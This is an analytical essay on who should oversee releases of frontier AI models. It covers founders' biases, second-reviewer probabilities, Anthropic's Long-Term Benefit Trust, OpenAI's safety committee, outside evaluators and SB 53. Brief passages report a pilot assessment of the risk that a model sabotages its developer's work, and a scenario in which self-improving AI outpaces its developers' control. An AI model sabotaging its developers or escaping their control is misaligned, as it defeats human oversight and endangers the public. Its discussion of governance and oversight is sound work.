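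*Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment with 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. Everyone read the same file from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Half the students played the plaintiff and half the defendant, and all of them predicted what a real judge who read the same file had awarded. Students whose predictions came close earned a small bonus. The plaintiffs' predictions were still about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants', and the two sides were about $17,700 apart on what would be a fair settlement. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret evidence or fairness in one's own favour.

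*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a later version of the experiment with 94 pairs of students. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and the rest afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 in the first group and about $6,900 in the second, and 28% of pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Most of the disagreement seems to come from knowing one's side while reading, presumably because it affects which facts a reader notices and trusts. A founder always reads a model's test results after taking its side, because they approved the project. An outside reviewer can at least form a view of the evidence without having backed the model first.

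Babcock and Loewenstein also offer some support for founder oversight. When they asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% without the exercise. A founder could do something similar by writing down the best arguments against each release. This would take little time and is probably worth doing. However, the researchers imposed the exercise on the students, while a founder doing it alone would also decide how hard to try and when the list is long enough.

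The students had no experience of litigation, and experts might be less biased. But Babcock and Loewenstein reported the same bias about fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Those negotiators were openly taking sides, however, while a founder assessing a model is supposed to be impartial. Auditors are a closer comparison, because a company pays them to judge its accounts and the law expects them to be objective.

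Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors had five years of experience on average. The researchers chose problems to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, so the task was somewhat like interpreting an ambiguous safety test. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither age nor years of experience affected the answers.

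A gap of eight percentage points is modest, and these were hypothetical cases. But the groups differed only in a line of text about who had hired them, and the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. A founder has a much stronger tie to their own model than these auditors had to an imaginary client.

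Moore and colleagues then tested whether people in this position know that they are exaggerating. They recruited 112 members of the public, many of them probably students, and assigned each to be a buyer, a seller, or an adviser to one of them in the sale of a company. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned extra money if it fell within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. An adviser who had been exaggerating deliberately would have stopped here. Yet the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

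The researchers argued that tougher criminal penalties for fraud, such as those the United States introduced in 2002, are based on the assumption that a biased auditor could choose to be objective. An auditor who sincerely believes the biased figure sees nothing to correct, even under threat of prison. By the same reasoning, making founders personally liable for a disaster would give them a strong reason to estimate the risk correctly, but not the ability to do so.

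The same experiment gives some evidence that independence is not mainly a matter of money. Advisers' private valuations did not differ detectably according to whether they earned a flat fee, earned a share of the outcome, or hoped that their client would give them more work. In another experiment, with 112 further participants, a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client made no detectable difference either. Advisers who never met their client were biased by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, though this difference could easily have been chance. Apparently, being on someone's side was enough to bias an adviser. The sums in these experiments were a few dollars, so the results reveal little about the effect of shares worth billions. But they do suggest that a company cannot make a risk officer independent just by cancelling the officer's bonus, if the officer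 still belongs to the team that wants to ship the model.

How well expertise protects people from error probably depends on how quickly they learn of their mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argued that experts develop reliable intuitions when their field is regular enough to learn from and gives prompt feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. A founder who underestimates a 3% risk of catastrophe will see nothing go wrong 97 times out of 100, and may conclude that the estimate was right. Scientific training does not seem to solve the problem. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people reason about science, pointed out in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers have found that expert scientists at least sometimes weigh evidence in favour of the conclusions they hope for.

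### Decisions the founder has already paid for

By the time the safety results arrive, the founder has usually chosen to train the model and spent a great deal of money on it. No later decision can recover this sunk cost, so it should not affect whether to release the model. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one chose it and has already invested in it.

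The psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), an experiment with 240 business students. Each student played an executive at a struggling company, and some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves gave the division they had chosen 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly, compared with 46.0% if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited someone else's choice.

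Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students, using decisions about advertising and product design, and found no escalation in five of them. They also criticised Staw's design because it did not give students enough information to work out where the money would earn most, so some may have had sensible reasons for backing a division that was losing money. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the original experiment in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), also with 365 people. Their participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it.

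Other studies are more consistent with Staw's results. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported them. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people responded differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept their original ticket. What people have already invested therefore influences some of them, but the behavior of a few hundred students in 1976 is not enough to assume that a founder will keep putting money into a failing model.

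A simpler explanation may be enough. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argued in *Preference-based escalation* that people who choose an option mostly liked it to begin with, whereas those who inherit one include some who would never have chosen it. If they are right, Staw's students were sticking to an opinion more than defending a past mistake. This makes little difference for oversight, because on either explanation the person who decided to build a model is likely to view it more favourably than someone who had no part in the decision.

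The practical suggestion is to give the later review to someone who did not make the first decision. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. But a close colleague may not be independent enough, because people can take on someone else's sunk costs. In the *Vicarious Entrapment* experiments, participants who imagined the situation from the first decision-maker's point of view put more money into the failing course than those who did not. A co-founder who has sat through every meeting about a model probably shares that point of view already.

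### Blind spots and moral credit

Founders may fail to correct for their own bias, or to ask for help, because they may not see it. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people think they are less prone to common biases than others are. When the researchers explained that most people rate themselves too favourably, most participants still insisted that their own favourable ratings were accurate.

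This finding has held up much better than Staw's. In *Agency and Self-Other Asymmetries in Perceived Bias and Shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with 969 people. Participants rated themselves less biased than others by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect in psychology. Intelligence does not appear to help. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people who scored higher on tests of thinking ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. So even a very intelligent founder who looks for bias in themselves and finds none has learned very little about whether they are biased.

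The problem can also grow over time. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals who remain unaware of how compromised they are. The founder of an AI company might accept a slightly weaker safety argument for each new model, comparing it each time with the last one they accepted, without ever deciding to lower the standard.

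Founders also help write the rules that bind them, as Amodei does at Anthropic. To test whether professionals judge such rules fairly, George Loewenstein and other researchers asked them about conflict-of-interest policies for their own field and for another. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they found a self-interested bias among physicians and a stronger one among financial planners. Loewenstein concluded that these professionals should take part in drafting the policies that govern them. That seems right for founders too, since they know things about their models that an outsider would miss, but the bias is a reason for someone else to have the final say over the rules.

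Some critics of founder oversight argue that a record of good deeds makes the problem worse. In psychology, moral licensing is the idea that people who have behaved well feel freer to behave badly afterwards. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just been given a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to prefer a man for a job. A founder who has pledged 80% of their shares to charity might similarly feel that nobody, including themselves, needs to question their motives for a release.

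The evidence for this is weak. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott adjusted for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019), one method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another found no effect. Laboratory studies of licensing also don't involve decisions like a founder's. The pledge still counts in the founders' favour, and critics who treat it as a warning sign are relying on one of the less reliable findings in psychology.

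### When a second reviewer helps

So far the critics have shown at most that a founder's estimate may be wrong. A second reviewer helps only if they catch mistakes the founder misses, which depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that the founder and the reviewer each miss 20% of dangerous releases, and that either of them can stop a release. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given dangerous release with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their mistakes are correlated, the figure is higher. When two reviewers each miss a share *p* of dangerous releases and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability that both miss one is

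p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the share they would both miss by coincidence, and the second is the extra share they both miss because they think alike. The second term follows from the definition of correlation, since *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of each reviewer's errors. With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.7, they both miss 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 15.2% of dangerous releases. An independent reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous releases that the founder misses, while the like-minded one catches only 24%. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches none of them, and the company still misses 20% of all dangerous releases.

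This answers part of the argument that only founders and their close colleagues understand the technology well enough to check it. Suppose an outside reviewer knows much less and misses 40% of dangerous releases, twice as many as the founder. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the founder's, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of dangerous releases get past both of them, about half as many as get past the founder and the like-minded expert. In this example, an independent reviewer would have to miss more than 76% before the like-minded expert was the better choice. Expertise still matters, but a company can give up a fair amount of it to get a reviewer who makes different mistakes.

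The correlation of 0.7 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the actual figure for the people who approve frontier models. A reviewer who copies the founder's verdict 70% of the time and judges independently the other 30% would produce exactly that correlation. The risk officer in the earlier example of real authority was in a similar position, able to form their own view on only 30% of releases. Two people can also make the same mistake without copying each other if they read the same report, trained in the same field and hold the same shares. All of these sources of shared error are present when a co-founder serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer alongside the CEO. The calculation also assumes that one refusal is enough to stop a release, which Anthropic's policy does not guarantee.

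By the same reasoning, many supposedly independent arrangements are weak, because an outsider with no shares and a secure seat who relies on the founder's summary of the evidence will mostly repeat the founder's mistakes. Requiring people to justify their judgments to others may help. In experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to do so reasoned more carefully and showed less of several biases, but only if the researchers told them before they saw the evidence. On this evidence, a company should arrange the review before the founder first looks at the test results, and reviewers should expect to give reasons of their own. Kunda also noted that careful reasoning doesn't always help, and in one experiment it made people give more weight to irrelevant information.

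Independent reviewers have their own bias, towards caution. If a model they approved causes a disaster, people will blame them, but few will notice the lost benefits of a harmless model they held back. Suppose a company considers 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous like the one in the example and 90 are harmless and worth 100 each. The founder alone misses two of the dangerous ones, at a net loss of 200 each. An independent reviewer reduces the number missed to 0.4 on average, which prevents losses of 1.6 × 200 = 320. But if the reviewer also wrongly stops 9 of the harmless models for good, that loses 900, so adding the reviewer leads to a net loss of 580.

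Defenders of founder oversight should emphasize this argument more, because it doesn't depend on the founder being wise. Its strength depends on how much is lost with each mistaken refusal. If a refusal leads to a few more weeks of testing, at a loss of 10 for each model, the 9 mistakes lose only 90 and the reviewer is well worth having. A company would therefore benefit from letting developers return with better evidence after a refusal. Like the earlier argument about delay, this one weakens as the possible harm grows. With a harm of 100,000, the reviewer saves 4,640, which is more than the loss from mistaken refusals even if every refusal is permanent.

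### What outsiders can verify

Even if a founder were sincere, unbiased and right about every model, the public would have no way of knowing it. An insincere founder would give the same speeches about safety, publish similar policies and hire many of the same researchers, because a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers and reassures regulators.

A founder's promise to put safety first is weak evidence of sincerity if most insincere founders would make the same promise. To use invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a founder is sincere, and that all sincere founders and 95% of insincere ones make the promise. Hearing it should raise the outsider's estimate only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 71%. An act that insincere founders would dislike is better evidence. If 60% of sincere founders but only 10% of insincere ones would accept an overseer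 they could not dismiss, a founder's acceptance should raise the estimate from 70% to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.03), or about 93%. A sincere founder who was sure they didn't need an overseer might therefore still want one, because accepting it would help convince outsiders of their sincerity.

Some sincere founders may refuse oversight because they fear that the overseer would side with investors or know too little to be useful, so the example assumes that only 60% of sincere founders accept. A refusal then lowers the outsider's estimate that the founders are sincere from 70% to about 51%, which is evidence of insincerity but far from proof. Sacrifices such as giving up a profitable product are also evidence of commitment, but they show only what the founders wanted at the time.

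Anyone with the company's charter and contracts can check most of the conditions for an overseer's independence, such as who can dismiss the overseer. Outsiders cannot check a founder's commitment this way, because they cannot see into the founder's mind. They cannot see into an overseer's mind either, and a risk officer or outside director can be lazy, ambitious or secretly eager to please the founder. This makes it much harder to find out whether overseers use their position, since one who satisfies every condition may still accept the founder's account of a test without asking for the data.

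## The case for trusts, foundations and outside evaluators

One alternative to oversight by founders or hired risk officers is to give final authority to people who share the company's mission but neither run it nor profit from it. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors, and OpenAI has a non-profit foundation that controls the business. Some people would go further and rely on outsiders, such as independent testing organisations and governments.

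A trustee with no shares doesn't profit from a release, and didn't decide to train the model or spend a year hoping it would work, so most of the biases that affect founders don't apply. But the trustee knows far less than a founder about what the tests found. A trust or foundation can protect the public only if it has the power to stop a founder and learns in time when it needs to use that power.

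### The trust and the founders' share at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with a structure that separates ownership from control. Anthropic described its five classes of shares in its registration statement, and Lichtenberg explained them in more detail.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
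| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers most matters that shareholders decide, including the election of three of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share wins that vote whenever the founders agree with one another. The trust elects the other four directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust dates from 2023, but the founders' extra votes are new. The extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies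 for Mega-IPO*. A co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote, so none of them would lose their influence by keeping the 80% pledge.

If the trustees believed that Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, the four directors they elect could vote to halt the release or dismiss him. If those directors refused, the trust could replace them with people who would act. The founders could not outvote the trust on the replacements, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's seats.

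However, the trustees cannot block the model themselves. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Before the release, they would have to notice the problem and then persuade their directors or replace them.

The trust may have other powers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, said the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, described a more modest right in the charter then in force. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to act through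 its directors. The examples do not include an ordinary release to customers.

The trust's majority on the board is also narrow. Zinner notes that one of its four seats has an additional approval requirement. And for much of 2026 the trust had no majority. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates its majority to April 14, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. In May another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and by October 7 the trust had still not replaced him, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Under the charter of the time, the CEO could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So if the two groups had disagreed about a release, the vacancy alone could have given Amodei the deciding vote on the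 board that was supposed to oversee him.

A majority of the founders must also agree on how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't, it follows the split of the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. If the founders were deadlocked over whether the company was still being careful enough, investors would therefore choose three directors, even though the Class F share was supposed to protect the founders from them. The trust would keep its four seats.

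The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, KSL reported, which slows a hostile takeover because a buyer cannot replace every director at one election. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to take over when enough of them have left. If he is right, the trust will matter most when Anthropic can no longer rely on founder commitment.

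### How trustees get the job and how the trust could end

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

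Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety among other fields, but none of these four is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters less because the trustees mostly choose directors and don't review models themselves. A former central banker may be a good judge of whether a director will stand up to a chief executive. The trustees' varied careers also make them less likely to share the founders' blind spots. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" in which people really believe their work is for the good of humanity.

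One objection is that Anthropic's founders helped choose their own overseers. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that their role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Turnover has weakened this objection. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees still serving, so the founders did not directly choose the other three current trustees. But people often choose successors who think as they do, and a trust that started with the founders' allies could stay friendly to them for decades.

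The founders also hear about new trustees in advance, because the trust must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, and Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on it. The notice doesn't give her a veto, but it lets her argue against a candidate before the appointment. Most companies listed on Nasdaq must have independent directors in charge of nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust, which is meant to limit the founders, has power over the board that makes Anthropic a "controlled company", as KSL reported. Anthropic is using the exemption to give Daniela Amodei her seat on the committee.

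Anthropic also designed the trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. When it announced the trust in 2023, it explained that it had done this in case the experiment went badly. In June, Fortune (2026) described this as investors' power to end the arrangement by supermajority.

It is less clear who would have to agree now. One reported threshold is 85%, but that figure does not appear in the opening pages of Anthropic's registration statement, which summarise the powers of each class. In the charter in force in early October, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement, also unpublished, could restrict whom the trust appoints as directors. Mowshowitz, who read the registration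 statement, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If ending the trust required 85% of the general vote, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. A hostile investor who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% and could not end the trust without the founders. This protection from investors is a point in the rule's favour, but the rule would do less to protect the trust from popular founders whose shareholders wanted a dispute settled quickly.

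If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the founders would need their employees' support to remove the overseer. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they care about safety, so they might refuse. But they also work for the founders, and many own shares. The overseer would therefore be more independent than one the founders could dismiss alone, but not fully independent.

### The safety committee and the Mythos decision

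The two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, did not owe their seats to the founders. Narasimhan also has useful experience from years in an industry where companies cannot sell a drug until a regulator has examined the evidence. But neither man is an AI researcher. Unless the committee has its own technical advisers, it has to rely on management to explain what the tests mean. It would then be in the same position as the risk officer who has a formal veto but can form an independent view on only some of the releases.

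The CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make their decision before the directors and trustees receive it. The board would therefore have to reverse a decision, which is harder than making one, especially if customers are already using the model.

The trustees reportedly had a role in Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. If they saw the evidence before the decision, they had more influence than the written policy guarantees. That would be encouraging, because it would mean the founders treat the trust as more than a formality. But management favoured caution in that case, and founders may be less eager to consult the trustees about a model they want to release.

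### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's overseers have more direct power than Anthropic's. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Stokel-Walker reported that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Anthropic's trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors.

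The same agreement gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the authority to require changes to safety procedures, and even to halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can act if it disagrees with Sam Altman about whether a model is safe enough, without having to replace any directors or prove that someone broke a rule. Because OpenAI made the agreement with a public official, it cannot remove this power as easily as it could rewrite a voluntary policy.

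The foundation is less independent than Anthropic's trust, however. The trust's Class T share pays nothing, while the foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, so a successful release gives it more money to spend on charity. That motive is better than personal profit, but the foundation still has a financial reason to favor release, as does a founder who has promised to give shares away.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Altman was on both when the restructuring took effect. A director who approves a growth plan in one meeting may have to question its safety in another. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she considered the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit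 mainly giving out grants.

The restructuring terms address part of this conflict by requiring the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This rule helps when a director is tempted to trade safety for money, but it does little about motivated reasoning, because a director can sincerely believe that a profitable model is safe.

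A better safeguard is to have some directors sit on only one board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. An observer hears what the directors hear but does not share responsibility for their business decisions, so the arrangement comes close to solving the information problem without creating a new conflict of interest.

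### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and was one of the original trustees of Anthropic's trust. His appointment as a trustee shows that a company can find an overseer who understands frontier models and does not work for its founder.

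In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the annual risk to rise. He warned that his estimates express his own beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

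Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and added that joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. A respected overseer can make a company look safer than it is. If Christiano could not change anything, his presence on the board would still reassure people, and resigning might be the clearest way for him to signal the problem.

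His reasons also suggest a possible gap in the committee's powers. He is especially worried about AI systems that take over AI research and improve so quickly that their developers lose control. He estimates that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in almost a decade. A company could use such systems internally for months before it released anything. The power to halt a release would then come too late, and the committee would have to use its broader authority to require changes in safety procedures, and do so faster than most boards act.

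Christiano wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and he did not ask the public to trust him or his colleagues. A committee bound by confidentiality cannot by itself make a developer's behavior and results verifiable to outsiders.

### Evaluators from outside the company

Some people therefore want outsiders to examine the evidence as well. The summary of an October article by the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) reads "Anthropic's mission needs machinery." Anthropic's policy already provides part of that machinery. When it calls for an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. This gives outsiders more evidence than the company's word, and strict conflict-of-interest rules make the reviewers more independent than the Responsible Scaling Officer.

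In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in 2026 METR also questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while affirming that the risk was low.

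Anthropic can fairly point to METR's agreement, but METR's criticism of the method may matter more. A weak method can produce the same reassuring answer whether a model is harmless or dangerous. It is much better to fix the method before a dangerous model arrives, but METR cannot make Anthropic do so.

A reviewer who sees only a finished report also depends on what the company chose to put in it. Embedded evaluators would address this problem by working inside an AI company, with access similar to an employee's, while answering to an outside organisation. They could read internal discussions, watch staff run tests, and informally ask a researcher why a result had been dropped from the draft. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will take on embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but that its other proposals for pacing AI development are conditional on other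 companies joining in.

The idea resembles the way American regulators have placed examiners inside large banks. After the financial crisis, the Columbia professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they examined. Evaluators who spend months beside friendly and impressive researchers may likewise start to see the model as those researchers do. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would paying them from a fund the company does not control and guaranteeing their right to publish. Evaluators invited in by an AI company also lack the legal authority of bank examiners, so the company can ask them to leave.

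Evaluators and trustees have complementary weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder is about to release a dangerous model. Outside directors have a 50% chance of seeing the important evidence in time, a 60% chance of recognising the danger if they do, and a 50% chance of then overruling the founder. They stop 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% of such releases. An embedded evaluator has a 90% chance of seeing the evidence and the same 60% chance of recognising the danger, but can only warn the founder, who listens 30% of the time. The evaluator therefore stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 16% of such releases.

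If the evaluator takes the warning to the directors and they act on half of such warnings, the figure rises to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%. This is still low because the directors remain reluctant to overrule the founder, but it is almost twice what either the evaluator or the directors could achieve alone. It requires no new legal powers, only that the evaluator report directly to the board. An evaluator who reports only to the CEO would lose most of this advantage.

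### What California law requires

Governments can make some of this compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
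- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
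- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and not retaliate against those who do

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a founder who privately believes a model is dangerous now breaks the law by telling the public that it is safe.

SB 53 does not require an independent risk officer, an outside audit or anyone's permission to release a model. A company must disclose how involved outside evaluators were, but it can comply by reporting that none were. The law mainly holds companies to rules they write themselves. Its threshold for computing power could also miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

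The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 16 minutes of revenue. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

Companies also influence the laws that govern them. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei said that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. This counts in the founders' favour, since a company that wanted only to avoid scrutiny would not have asked for more. But Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had also written a weaker compliance framework alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on the internal use of models, and had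 given Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei defended the framework, saying it was needed for flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. The case for consulting founders on the rules but leaving the final say to others applies to laws too.

### Overseers who answer to nobody

A different risk is that people with no stake in a company may use their power over it badly, and nobody can remove them. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has raised this objection to directors who serve a mission rather than shareholders. The best-known precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

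When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever had to deal with the political and financial consequences but could not vote the independent directors out. A trust with power over an AI company could likewise pursue its members' own opinions, or block harmless models for years and deprive people of useful medicines or cheaper services.

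But Unilever overrode the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's and sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream. The directors sued and later settled. They sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing them over Gaza. In late 2025 the ice cream business's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced term limits and other rules that forced out the board's long-serving chair. A contract put the directors in charge of the mission, but the parent company controlled the money and operations. For AI oversight, such weak directors are at least as worrying as directors with too much power.

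Anthropic's trust has more power than the Ben & Jerry's board because it elects most of the whole company's directors, who can dismiss the CEO. Fried's objection therefore applies more strongly to the trust. There is no complete answer, since anyone who can remove a bad trustee can also threaten a good one, but a company can choose who holds that power. Large shareholders would be a poor choice because they profit from releases. A court or a state attorney general has no such stake and could remove a trustee for serious misconduct without reviewing every decision. Longer, non-renewable terms would also make trustees less dependent on their colleagues' approval than one-year terms do.

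OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware will also last only as long as those officials are willing to keep it. Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, adding that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

### Enforcing a mission

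The mission is hard to enforce. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, addressed the problem in a November 2026 report. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic, which like OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The few listed companies of this kind, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, offer little guidance because they are much smaller and do nothing as dangerous.

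Delaware law, which governs both companies, also allows only shareholders to sue directors for failing to balance the public benefit against profit. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a model might harm have no such right, and the investors who do are unlikely to sue directors for favoring profit. A charity or a small group of worried shareholders could buy enough stock to bring a case, but a court would probably hesitate to replace the directors' judgment about AI risk with its own.

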